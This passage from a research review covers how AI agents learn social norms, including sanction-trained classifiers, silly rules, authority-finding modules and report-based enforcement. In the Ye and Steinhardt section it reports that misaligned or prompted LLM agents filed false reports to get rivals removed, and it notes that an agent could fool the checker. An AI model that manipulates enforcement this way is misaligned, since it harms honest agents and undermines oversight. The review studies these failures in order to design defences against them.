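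Jiang and colleagues asked five annotators about the public's hard questions and treated the majority answer as correct. If five people drawn at random judged the late payment, the majority would call it wrong about 68% of the time and acceptable about 32% of the time, so the "correct" label would depend partly on which five people answered. A model that always gave the community's true majority view would be marked incorrect in about a third of such cases. Jiang and colleagues reported separate results for questions on which the annotators disagreed, which helps, but they still scored each answer as right or wrong.

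Training can preserve the split or erase it. A model like Delphi learns by reducing a penalty that grows as it gives less probability to the answer in the data. If the data include every annotator's answer, and p is the probability the model gives to "wrong", the average penalty is

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 0.6, so the model learns the true share. If the data include only the majority label, the penalty is −log p, which is lowest when p is 1. Delphi+ kept the differing answers to the public's queries. But Social Chemistry has only 365,000 sets of labels for its 292,000 rules, so most rules probably have just one set, and we can't tell from it whether a second person would have agreed.

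The difference can change what an agent does. Suppose the purchasing agent follows the disapproval rule with a weight of 20 and also has the option of paying late and inventing an invoice query as an excuse. Everyone would condemn that option.

| Action | Gain | Share who call it wrong | Score using the majority label | Score using the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on time | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
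| Pay late, openly, in return | 15 | 60% | −5 | 3 |
| Pay late and invent a query | 18 | 100% | −2 | −2 |

With the majority label, the agent pays on time. It also ranks the invented query above the open delay, because the label makes the two look equally wrong. With the share, it pays late openly. A designer may not want that either, since most people object to it. But the agent needs the share to tell a contested case apart from fraud, so that it can ask a person.

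Even the share of people who make a given judgment does not show which groups they belong to. The 60% might be spread evenly across the trade, or might consist of every small supplier, with every large buyer in the other 40%. The second case is a conflict of interest, and an evaluator would need separate predictions for each group to detect it. A prediction of 0.6 could also mean that people agree and the model is unsure what they think. More data would reduce the model's uncertainty but not the disagreement in a divided community.

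In 2021, Jiang and colleagues listed predicting a distribution of opinions as a question for future research.

### How well newer models predict moral judgments

General-purpose language models have since become much better at predicting moral judgments, but their predictions don't necessarily reflect how much people disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes tests based on the Moral Machine, a study that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. In a 2024 study by Takemoto, larger models came close to people's average preferences, but where people leaned toward one choice, the models made that choice almost every time. A model that did this with the late payment would predict nearly 100% disapproval instead of 60%, so the agent would in effect be using a single label again.

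Earlier studies summarised in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models' moral answers vary too little. Another study found that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. An evaluator that did this might give a retailer's agent only the retailer's view of late payment, when the designer wanted the supplier's view as well.

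Cultural differences remain a weakness. Delphi correctly treated a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters in six languages. The models' judgments changed with the language and generally matched human judgments best in English, even when the human judgments came from China. Their reasoning changed little across languages and was mostly utilitarian in five of the six. A designer therefore can't get a Chinese community's view just by translating the question into Chinese.

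*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models with international surveys and found that the models understated differences between countries. This is weaker evidence about current systems because the models tested included GPT-2 Large, from 2019.

The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4 and may already match Delphi on the Norm Bank. But a high score on it would mostly show that a model can predict the judgments of American crowd workers, usually with only one judgment per rule. To test whether a model can predict a 60–40 split in opinion, or a different split in another country, researchers need many answers to the same question from each community.

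## The Classifier Norm Model: agents that learn norms by watching who is punished

Surveying many people in every community would be slow and expensive, but people often express disapproval without being asked. Drivers honk at each other, and customers leave one-star reviews. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses sanctions of this kind as training data. Its design, the Classifier Norm Model, gives each agent a classifier that predicts what its group will punish. Unlike classifiers trained on people's written judgments, this one starts with no data and learns while the agents play.

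### A game in which every punishment is public

The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, had a practical reason to rely on sanctions. Self-driving cars from rival companies have to share the road, but the companies may not want to reveal what their cars are trained to maximise, and human drivers can't broadcast their rewards. Any driver can still sanction another by honking. If cars stored honks in a common database, a car that moved to a new city could learn the local customs from it.

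In the games, an agent punishes another by "zapping" it with a short-range beam. Whenever an agent has another within range, the game tells all agents which one could have zapped which, what the potential punisher saw, and whether it fired. A zap counts as disapproval, and holding back counts as approval.

Both halves of this definition are crude. If the small supplier with the late invoice kept quiet because it couldn't afford to lose the retailer's orders, the definition would count its silence as approval. Agents also zap rivals to get at food first, and the classifier can't distinguish those zaps from ones that express disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the earliest pattern their classifiers learned may have been to zap whoever was competing for a visible berry.

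### From punishments to a prediction

Each agent's classifier is a neural network that looks at a single frame of the game, taken just before the decision to zap or hold back. For that situation *c* it outputs Ψ(c), a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more the situation resembles ones in which agents have punished. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, the same kind of penalty that teaches a model like Delphi:

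L = −(1/M) × Σ [ z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)) ]

Here M is the number of opportunities to punish, and z is 1 if the agent zapped and 0 if it held back. If the classifier outputs 0.8, the event adds 0.22 to the sum when the agent zapped and 1.61 when it held back.

The researchers averaged the loss separately over a sample of 32 zaps and a sample of 1,024 occasions when agents held back, so the two kinds of event count equally however rare zapping is. An output above 0.5 therefore means that agents punish in this situation more often than they do on average, even if they still punish rarely. For example, if agents zap 3% of all agents who come within range but 10% of grey ones, a well-trained classifier would output about 0.78 for a grey agent.

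### The bonus for punishing with the group

The classifier's output affects behaviour through a bonus that the designers add to the agent's reward:

+α if the agent zaps and Ψ(c) is at least 0.5

−β if the agent zaps and Ψ(c) is below 0.5

0 if the agent doesn't zap

In the berry-planting game, α was 0.2 and β was 0.4, so the penalty for punishing against the group's pattern was twice the reward for punishing in line with it. Suppose an agent's classifier outputs 0.8 when a grey agent is in range, then 0.3 a moment later when a red agent is in range instead.

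| Agent in range | Classifier's output | Bonus for zapping | Bonus for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Red | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 |

If only the bonus mattered, the agent should zap the grey agent and leave the red one alone. An output of 0.51 would earn the same 0.2 as an output of 0.99, because only the threshold matters. If the agent doesn't zap the grey agent, it only misses the bonus. The penalty won't always stop it from zapping the red agent, because if doing so would win it a berry worth 2, it would still gain 1.6 after the penalty.

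The threshold makes a weak habit stronger. In the example above, agents zapped one grey agent in ten, but the bonus now rewards zapping every grey agent. As more agents do so, the record contains more zaps of grey agents, and each agent's classifier becomes more confident. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

### Where compliance comes from

The bonus depends only on how an agent punishes others, not on whether it does its share of the work. The agent learns to comply mainly because other agents zap it. A first zap freezes it for 25 steps. If a second comes soon enough, the agent loses 10 points and is removed from the game for another 25 steps.

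The policy receives the classifier's yes-or-no prediction as an extra input, which might help the agent learn what its group dislikes. But the classifier predicts whether the group would punish in the scene in front of the agent, not how others would judge the agent's own next move.

So these agents use a version of the disapproval rule when they decide whom to punish and the penalty rule for everything else. A purchasing agent built this way would publicly criticise other retailers for paying late, but pay late itself whenever it expected no complaint. In Adam Smith's account, people first criticise others and then learn to judge themselves. The model includes only the first step. A designer could add the second, which Vinitsky and colleagues did not try, by having the classifier score the agent's own conduct as an onlooker would see it and subtracting that score from the agent's reward.

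### Planting berries and cleaning up pollution

The researchers tested the model in two games that reward a group for working together on a single goal. In each, agents may fail to agree on the goal, or may leave the work to others.

In the berry game, 16 agents live in a field of red, green and blue berries and can replant any bush in another colour. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so a field of one colour produces roughly three times as many berries as an even mix. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and half get 2 for a green one, and they all get 1 point for any other colour. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, so a grey agent is usually a free rider.

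In the cleaning game, agents eat apples that grow only if the group clears pollution. There are two types of pollution, and cleaning both equally is no better than cleaning neither, so the agents have to settle on one.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, and compared their agents with agents that learned the same way but without the classifier or bonus. The classifiers soon predicted punishments accurately. In the berry game, the most common colour came to cover more than half the field on average. In the cleaning game, groups became better at concentrating on one type of pollution. The group's total reward rose in both games, even after counting the losses from being zapped and leaving out the bonus.

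The gain came from a change in whom agents zapped, not from less zapping. Agents zapped each other about as often as before in the berry game, and more often in the cleaning game. Berry planters of the dominant colour became safer than free riders and planters of the second most common colour, which gave every agent a reason to join the majority.

These norms depend on the colours that the game assigns, because the classifier sees only one frame and needs a visible sign of what an agent has been doing. In an earlier version of the berry game, a group that had nearly filled the field with one colour had little left to plant, so agents who had done their share turned grey when they ate, and the others took them for free riders. Agents learned to manipulate the sign by recolouring berries rapidly so that they wouldn't look like free riders. The researchers then changed the game so that agents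 in a nearly uniform field seldom turned grey. A purchasing agent that other firms judged by its visible paperwork might similarly learn to produce paperwork to influence their judgment.

### Removing parts of the model

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers changed the design in three ways, with ten runs of the cleaning game for each.

In the full model, the classifier stops learning after 50 million steps in the cleaning game and 100 million in the berry game. When the researchers let it keep learning, the group's reward rose sharply early in training and then fell. They are not sure why. One possibility is that once agents stop doing something that gets them punished, the record no longer contains examples of it, so the classifier may stop classifying it as wrong and the behaviour can return. Another is that agents that have recently started to cooperate may still get zapped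 at random for a while, and the classifier may learn from this to classify cooperation as deserving punishment.

This makes the model hard to use in a community whose norms change, because a frozen classifier cannot learn new norms and one that keeps learning may lose the old ones.

When each agent learned only from the punishments it saw itself, groups still did better than those without the model, but not as well as with public sanctions. So sharing information about punishments, through gossip or a database, helps but isn't essential.

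The researchers also set the bonus and the penalty to 0.9, instead of the usual 1 and 2. The group's reward fell slightly but stayed above the baseline. This test doesn't isolate the effect of the two-to-one ratio, because it also changed the size of the penalty. A penalty of 2 outweighs the reward of 1 for an apple, but with a penalty of 0.9, an agent that zaps a hard worker to get an apple makes a small net gain.

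None of these tests kept the bonus while hiding the classifier's prediction from the policy, so they don't show how much the prediction itself helps an agent comply.

### Blue fields

In some runs of the berry game, the field turned mostly blue. The agents' early moves are close to random, and in those runs they happened to plant somewhat more blue berries and to zap agents that planted other colors. The classifiers learned this pattern, the bonus strengthened it, and the group then punished anyone who planted red or green berries, which every agent would rather eat.

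A blue field is better than no agreement, since it grows about three times as many berries as an even mix. But each blue berry is worth 1 to every agent, while berries in an all-red or all-green field are worth 1.5 on average, so the group gives up about a third of what it could have had. No single agent can fix this, because one that starts planting red gets zapped and changes too little of the field to benefit. In a few blue runs the colours drifted slightly late in training, perhaps because no agent prefers blue.

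The classifiers in these runs correctly predicted that the group would punish a red planter, and a newcomer that learned from the same record would predict the same. But the record doesn't show that every member of the group would prefer a different rule. Sanctions show which rule a group enforces, but not why the group started enforcing it, whom it benefits or whether anyone still wants it. More data of the same kind would only make the classifiers more confident in their prediction.

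Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their design might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms in some other game. In the berry game, an agent can change its colour by changing what it plants. If agents instead carried a mark they could not change, and the group happened at first to zap marked agents slightly more often, the same process would turn that accident into steady persecution that no marked agent could escape by behaving well. The researchers regard the possibility of bad norms as an advantage for social scientists who want to study how they arise. It is also a reason for designers who want an agent to treat people well not to have its evaluator learn only from sanctions.

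### Why a group might benefit from pointless rules

Some arbitrary norms do less harm than planting blue. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018, published at a conference in 2019), Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield ask why human societies have so many rules that seem to help nobody. They call a rule "important" if one person's obedience directly benefits someone else, as with speed limits, and "silly" if it doesn't, as with dress codes. The people who follow silly rules often take them very seriously.

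The main example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, which they smoke over a grill, and they keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips that ethnographers recorded, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine, since they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A robot that learned to make arrows might sensibly skip smoking the feathers. But the feathers are evidently part of a norm, because the others in the village mock one man who makes overlong arrows with brightly coloured feathers, and he doesn't mix with them.

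The proposed explanation is that silly rules let people see whether their neighbours enforce rules at all. In the model, the 100 members of a group meet in pairs, one as the possible victim of a broken rule and the other as a bystander. A potential rule-breaker obeys if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if it is obeyed and loses 1 if it is broken. When the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. Punishers lose a small amount at every meeting by showing that they punish. Members can leave the group for good and get 0, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half the group are punishers.

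Suppose 60% of members are punishers, but a shock has left everyone unsure of it. In the model, members then start as if they had met 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, which gives an estimate of 60% based on almost no evidence. If the next bystander doesn't punish, the estimate drops to 1.2/3, or 40%, and leaving starts to look sensible. A member who began with 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers would drop only to 59%. Silly rules give members more chances to see who punishes. If nine rules in ten are silly, a member has ten meetings in the time that would otherwise bring one, and only one of the ten has anything at stake. After six punishers and four non-punishers, the estimate is back at 60%, now based on more evidence.

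The simulations, with 1,000 groups for each setting, support this. After the shock, about 75% of the groups in which 90% of the rules were silly survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members left on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40% of members were actually punishers, so that members were better off leaving, the groups with many silly rules broke up faster. In stable groups whose members already knew that most people punished, silly rules only added costs. At a cost of 0.02 per meeting, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed.

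The result depends on the assumption that silly rules add meetings without replacing important ones. That seems reasonable for dress codes, which people can check at a glance, but less reasonable for four hours a day of arrow-making.

### Practice in punishing

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) reports another benefit in a game closer to Vinitsky's. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, gather berries of 24 colours worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes 100 steps to work, after which every berry the agent eats is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it can hardly tell which one poisoned it.

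The researchers compared three versions. With no rules, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. In the "important rule" version, an agent that ate this berry appeared in a different colour to the others. If another agent zapped it, the attacker gained 15 points and the marked agent lost 35. If an agent zapped an unmarked agent, the attacker lost 20 points and the victim lost 35. The "silly rule" version also applied the same taboo to one harmless berry.

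Agents learned to avoid the poison under both sets of rules. Once they had learned, the group earned more than it did with no rules, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. The groups with the silly rule did best in the middle of training. In a comparison of 15 populations under each set of rules, the silly-rule groups earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten training periods. The differences in the fourth and fifth periods remained significant after correction for the ten comparisons.

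Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. When two berries are forbidden, agents have more offenders to zap, and chasing an offender takes the same skill whichever berry it ate. Agents therefore learn to punish well earlier, which teaches the others to comply earlier. They also placed single agents in an empty room with one object. Agents trained with the silly rule avoided the poisonous berry more and zapped a marked player more readily.

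The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. Among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more early in training spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). Among the silly-rule populations the correlation was −0.39, which could be chance with 15 populations, though they all punished a lot early on, so there was little variation to measure. A more direct test would be to give agents extra practice without the extra rule, such as by adding dummy offenders to zap.

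*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the study, also varied the game. The benefit tended to be larger with more players, more kinds of berry and a slower poison, although it did not rise steadily with any of them. Some populations relapsed into zapping innocent agents, all of them without the silly rule.

These agents have no internal moral evaluator. The game marks offenders and rewards agents for zapping them, much as a lawspeaker in medieval Iceland declared the law and left citizens to enforce it. Vinitsky and colleagues replaced the game's marking with a classifier that each agent learns for itself, which allowed groups to settle on a bad rule. Neither study of silly rules justifies the blue norm. A taboo on one harmless berry out of 24 does little harm and gives agents practice in enforcing a rule that protects them,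 whereas the blue norm takes the place of a better rule.

An evaluator trained only on sanctions could not tell these cases apart, since agents zap harmless and harmful breaches alike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an AI system that treats all enforced rules as equally important would compromise on safety as readily as on dress in an emergency that made it hard to obey every rule. But they also worry about machines that ignore silly rules. If thousands of self-driving cars ignored minor road courtesies, human drivers would have fewer chances to see whether anyone still enforced the important rules.

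### Learning from others' behaviour

Vinitsky's classifier learns as much from another agent's punishment as from its own agent's, but language models apparently don't. In the simulated cafés and shops of Li and colleagues, models' guesses about the hidden norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis was that the norm forbade moving close to members of another social group. It watched other agents make 173 such moves without penalty, but kept the hypothesis until it was penalised itself. By contrast, most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own mistakes.

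Training helped a little. After a small model was trained both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke the norm, its success rate on norms it had not seen before rose from 0 to 13.7%. Training on either skill alone gave 2% or less. Even with both kinds of training, the model hardly ever changed its conclusions because of what other agents did.

Compliance can be good evidence of a norm if an agent can interpret it. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan removed sanctions entirely. Their agents assume that others are following some set of rules and infer those rules from their behaviour, so they can learn even norms that everyone obeys. Newcomers learned norms quickly from experienced agents, and groups that started with no norms converged on shared ones. However, the researchers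 designed the agents to comply with whatever norms they infer, and leave open why an agent would otherwise comply.

An agent that learns from compliance can also mistake a habit for a norm, a risk that sanctions are supposed to remove. The normative modules of Wynn and colleagues made this mistake. In the test with a penalty, the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave some group members long-winded habits, such as opening every answer with a sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they tried in that role, both norm-following and accuracy on the exam questions fell by more than half. Modules that compared punished messages with accepted ones copied fewer habits, but still many.

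The Classifier Norm Model could make the same error. If every accepted message contained both the enforced phrase and a sonnet, both would predict acceptance in a classifier trained on the record. Wynn and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask whether the group would still have punished a message if one feature were changed. To find out, the newcomer would have to leave out the sonnet and risk a sanction if the sonnet turns out to be the norm.

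## Agents that learn which authority a group follows

If someone in the group announced which messages are punishable, the newcomer could find out whether the sonnet matters without risking a sanction. Many human groups have an authority that does this, such as a chief, a council of elders or a court. But several authorities may claim to speak for the group, and its members may ignore some of them. The newcomer must then learn which ones the group follows.

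### Why punishers need a shared label

In *What is Law?* (2011; final version 2012), Hadfield and Weingast ask how people can deter wrongdoing without police. Their model has one seller and two buyers, A and B, who trade in every period. Sometimes the seller can save money on one buyer's order, for example by using cheaper packaging, but doing so makes the goods worthless to that buyer. The buyers can punish the seller only by not buying for one period.

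Suppose the price is 10, paid in advance, proper delivery costs the seller 6, and money next month is worth 0.9 of money now. A seller who treats both buyers properly earns 8 this month and 8 next month, or 15.2 in today's money. Cheating one buyer brings in 14 this month. If only the cheated buyer stays away next month, the seller's total is 17.6, so cheating pays. If both stay away, the total is 14, and it doesn't. In general, a boycott deters the seller only if both buyers join in when

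δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ)

where P is the price, c is the cost of proper delivery and δ is the value of next month's money. Here c has to lie between about 4.7 and 6.4.

The buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating. A two-day delay might ruin a buyer that keeps little stock, while the other would hardly notice. If each buyer judges by a private standard, the other can't tell whether a complaint is fair, and the seller can't predict which cost-cutting measures will lead to a boycott. Hadfield and Weingast propose a classification institution with no power to punish. When a buyer complains, the institution announces whether the seller's conduct was wrongful, and both buyers boycott the seller if it was.

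The buyers in the model care only about their own profits, but Hadfield and Weingast argue that B would still give up a month's profitable trade over a wrong done to A, in order to protect itself. If B keeps buying, A and the seller will conclude that the institution's labels no longer serve B's interests. A will then stop boycotting too, and the seller can cheat them both.

This is worthwhile only if the institution agrees with B often enough. Suppose the goods are worth 20 to B, and an undeterred seller would cheat B in 10% of months. A boycott costs B the expected gain from one month's trade, 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8. If the institution condemns a share r of the acts that B considers wrong, deterrence saves B 2r a month. From next month onwards, those savings are worth 18r in today's money. B therefore boycotts if r is at least 8/18, or about 44%. With V for the value of the goods and θ for the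 chance that an undeterred seller cheats B, the condition is

r ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ) × ((1 − θ)V − P)/(θV)

If B doubts that A will join in, r has to be higher.

An evaluator that learns from opinions, as Delphi does, could predict what the buyers think and still be wrong about what they will punish, because they punish according to the institution's labels even where they privately disagree with them. An evaluator that learns from sanctions would have no data when the arrangement works, because nobody boycotts. An agent could still read the institution's labels, provided that it knows which institution the group acts on.

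### What the institution has to be like

Legal philosophers have long listed attributes that rules need to count as law. Hadfield and Weingast derive a similar list from the conditions that keep people willing to punish violations.

The labels must be general, because nobody can list every case in advance. People must be able to predict from rules or past decisions how the institution would label a new case. The labels must be stable, since B gives up profit now in return for later protection. They must also be clear, with a single body to settle doubtful cases. If the buyers read a ruling differently, B might mistakenly fail to boycott, and A could not tell whether the arrangement had broken down. The institution should be neutral, so that its labels don't depend on who applies them, and open, so that people can explain circumstances it doesn't know about.

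Finally, the labels must cover the interests of everyone whose participation the punishment requires, but need not cover anyone else's. If A and B belong to an elite and a third buyer is a peasant whose boycott isn't needed, the model allows the institution to deny the peasant any protection. An evaluator that correctly identified the authority would reproduce this exclusion.

An institution can also change a rule on purpose. In Vinitsky and colleagues' simulation, agents learned norms from punishment, without an announced authority. Once their fields were blue, no single agent could move the group to a better colour. An authority that everyone already followed might have moved the group by announcing "red".

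The model's weakest point is its assumption that a boycott needs every buyer to work. If a thousand suppliers were boycotting a customer who paid late, one supplier could quietly keep selling to that customer without ruining the boycott, so each would have less reason to join. Hadfield and Weingast show that this kind of collective enforcement can sustain itself once people expect it to, but they do not explain how a group comes to accept one institution over another.

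### An altar in the berry field

In *Altared Environments* (2024), Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues added a classification institution to a modified version of the berry-planting game. As before, the 16 agents gather the most berries if one colour fills the field. The map has an "altar" in the middle, a three-by-three patch that displays red berries. When an agent steps on it, the image enters the agent's memory.

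An agent loses 10 points when another agent zaps it. It gains 10 for zapping an agent that isn't marked as a red planter and loses 10 for zapping one that is. The researchers compared this version with two others. One had the same payoffs but no altar, so the rule was hidden. In the other, agents could zap but gained and lost nothing by it.

With free zapping, the agents never settled on a colour. After training, one colour covered more than 95% of the field halfway through an episode, both with the hidden rule and with the altar. But the agents with the altar earned more throughout training, even excluding what they gained or lost by punishing others. Under the hidden rule, several agents still planted other colours or ate without planting.

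In both versions, agents learned to stop zapping red planters. With the altar, they punished offenders increasingly often, but with the hidden rule they gradually stopped punishing anyone. Continued enforcement matters because agents have an incentive to stop planting once the field is red.

These results show that the altar helped, but they don't show that the agents learned to consult an authority. The altar always displayed red and the rule always favoured red, so an agent could have learned to zap anyone who wasn't red without looking at the altar. A better test would be to switch the altar and the payoffs to green after training and check whether agents that had visited the altar changed their behaviour sooner than agents that hadn't. Trivedi and colleagues expect agents that can read an altar to adapt faster to new environments, but they left altars that change to future work.

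The game also makes the altar authoritative by rewarding agents for enforcing its rule. In Hadfield's 2025 talk *Alignment is social*, an altar is authoritative only because everyone knows that everyone else consults it. The experiment therefore doesn't address the problem Hadfield and Weingast set out to solve, which is why anyone would take on the burden of punishing. Hadfield also suggests that a group's norms may be too hard to learn without such an institution, especially when the group has many silly rules. The game doesn't test this, because it had only one rule and agents mostly learned to follow it without an altar.

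### Finding the authority among several

A newcomer to a real community may meet several would-be authorities. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) gave a language model agent a component, called a normative module, for working out which authority the group follows. Wynn and colleagues later used the same name for a module that searches for a hidden rule instead of an authority.

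The agent joins a farming village called Skymeadow, with instructions to "be a good citizen". At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should harvest. The other villagers follow fixed policies and criticise anyone who harvests the wrong fruit. Before the agent acts, the module predicts whether the community and each chieftain would criticise each possible action. It then gives more weight to chieftains whose judgments match the community's.

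Suppose one chieftain calls for apples, one for bananas and one for plums. Each starts with a weight of 1, and a wrong prediction halves it. The newcomer harvests bananas and the villagers criticise it. The banana chieftain would have approved, so that chieftain's weight drops to 0.5. The same happens to the plum chieftain when the newcomer tries plums. The newcomer then harvests apples and nobody objects. The banana and plum chieftains would have objected, so their weights drop to 0.25, and the apple chieftain now has two-thirds of the total weight.

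The first test had a single chieftain, whom nobody obeyed. The villagers all harvested a different fruit from the one the chieftain recommended, and criticised anyone who followed the chieftain's advice. With only one other villager, the newcomer with the module often obeyed the chieftain, and did so more when there were more kinds of fruit to choose from. With five villagers, it almost completely stopped obeying. A newcomer without the module continued to obey at a high rate despite the criticism.

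The second test had several chieftains, but all the villagers followed the same one. The newcomer with the module harvested that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time in every version. The newcomer without it often failed to settle on the right fruit, especially when there were few villagers to criticise its mistakes.

The villagers made the task easier by sometimes naming the authority in their criticism, as when one scolded a neighbour for disobeying "Chieftain Ophilia's guidance", and by never changing their minds. The researchers ran each version only three times. They used GPT-4, so a current model might succeed at this task without a module. They did not compare the weighting method with asking the model directly whom the group obeys, so the benefit may come mostly from the extra questions.

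The module chooses actions by the criticism it expects, so it follows the penalty rule. It also assumes that the villagers criticise sincerely.

### When agents exploit the enforcers

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested what happens when some agents have a motive to accuse others falsely. Its simulations covered three settings: agents marketing products on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing companies sharing a lake. All the agents received written rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and could report one another. An agent that the system removed earned nothing more.

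Half the agents in each simulation were "bad". Some were models that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Others received prompts that ranged from instructions to win at all costs to explicit instructions to misuse the reporting system.

At first, the system immediately removed any agent that was reported. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned bad agents filed many false reports, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained the bad agents to misuse reports, but one planned to report a rival because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

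In the fishery, the same fine-tuned models mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this accuracy was also strategic. A marketer loses customers to any rival, whether or not the rival obeys the rules, but a company that overfishes harms everyone on the lake, so reporting it serves the reporter's own interests. Agents prompted to win at all costs filed false reports in the fishery too, and these eliminated most of the fishing companies within three rounds.

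Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways of handling reports more carefully. In the simplest, called Checked, a small language model examines the accused agent's recent actions and removes the agent only if it finds a clear violation. A reporter who files a false report faces no penalty and can try again in the next round. Backfire removes the reporter when the check rejects a report. This deters false reports, but it punishes an honest mistake as harshly as deliberate abuse.

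The other two methods track how reliable each agent's reports have been. RepVote gives each agent a reputation of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

where v is the number of its reports that the checker has confirmed and f is the number it has rejected. A new agent therefore starts at 2/3. When an agent files a report, its reputation is added to the target's suspicion score, and the checker steps in once that score reaches 2/3. A report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but one from an agent with a poor record isn't enough by itself.

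An agent can get around RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones. With two confirmed reports for every rejected one, its reputation stays at 2/3 however many false reports it files. EscRepVote prevents this by making each false report cost more than the last:

(2 + v)/(3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

After six confirmed reports and three rejected ones, an agent's reputation is 0.67 under RepVote and 0.30 under EscRepVote. After twelve confirmed and six rejected, it is still 0.67 under RepVote but falls to 0.18 under EscRepVote. To file ten false reports and keep its reputation at 2/3, an agent needs 20 true ones under RepVote and 330 under EscRepVote.

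The researchers scored each method by how well it removed violators while sparing agents that followed the rules. Removing agents at random would score 1. The table gives each method's scores against the fine-tuned bad agents, then its lowest score across all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

| Method | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
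| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

No method was best in all 12 combinations, but EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of them. Backfire did best when the bad agents had explicit instructions to misuse reports, because those agents filed so many false reports that Backfire soon removed them, but it did worse than chance against the fine-tuned chatbots. A designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect therefore has good reason to choose EscRepVote.

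The calculation about true and false reports covers one agent that keeps to a fixed mix of the two, not groups that coordinate their accusations. Ye and Steinhardt also note that a more sophisticated agent could try to fool the checker, a possibility their simulations did not include.

### Learning from unreliable sanctions

An evaluator that learns from sanctions can reliably predict disapproval only if people disapprove of what gets punished. Suppose the purchasing agent trades on a platform that removes any firm that another firm reports, and aggressive retailers report whoever outbids them for scarce stock. An evaluator that learned from the removals would correctly predict that outbidding a rival leads to punishment, and an agent on the penalty rule would have good reason to heed it. But people in the trade may see nothing wrong with a higher bid. An agent on the disapproval rule that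 used the same evaluator would treat fair competition as misconduct.

An agent that looks for an authority still has this problem if it identifies the authority by watching who gets criticised. In Skymeadow, criticism from five villagers was enough to make the newcomer abandon a chieftain. That was the right response because the five were the whole community. In a larger community, five agents acting together might persuade a newcomer to follow an authority that nobody else recognises.

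The Classifier Norm Model does not take into account who fired a zap. A designer could borrow from EscRepVote and weight each sanction by the punisher's record, but building that record requires checking whether past sanctions were justified. The checker in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations could do this because it had the written rules, whereas an agent still learning a community's norms has nothing comparable to check against.

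In Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyers boycott only after an institution has ruled on the complaint, so a false accusation does no harm if the institution rejects it. An evaluator in such a community could learn from the rulings and ignore the accusations. Where no such institution exists, the evaluator could at least consider what the accuser stands to gain. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that a reporting system might treat a report against a direct rival differently from one against a distant agent. A complaint about the late invoice would then count for less if it came from a competing retailer than if it came from a supplier in another trade.

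## The 2026 proposal for a digital impartial spectator

Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell want AI agents to be able to look up rulings of this kind while they work. Their March 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute sets out a research agenda for giving agents a digital counterpart of Smith's impartial spectator and for building new institutions that those agents could consult. It offers definitions, examples and designs, but no experiments.

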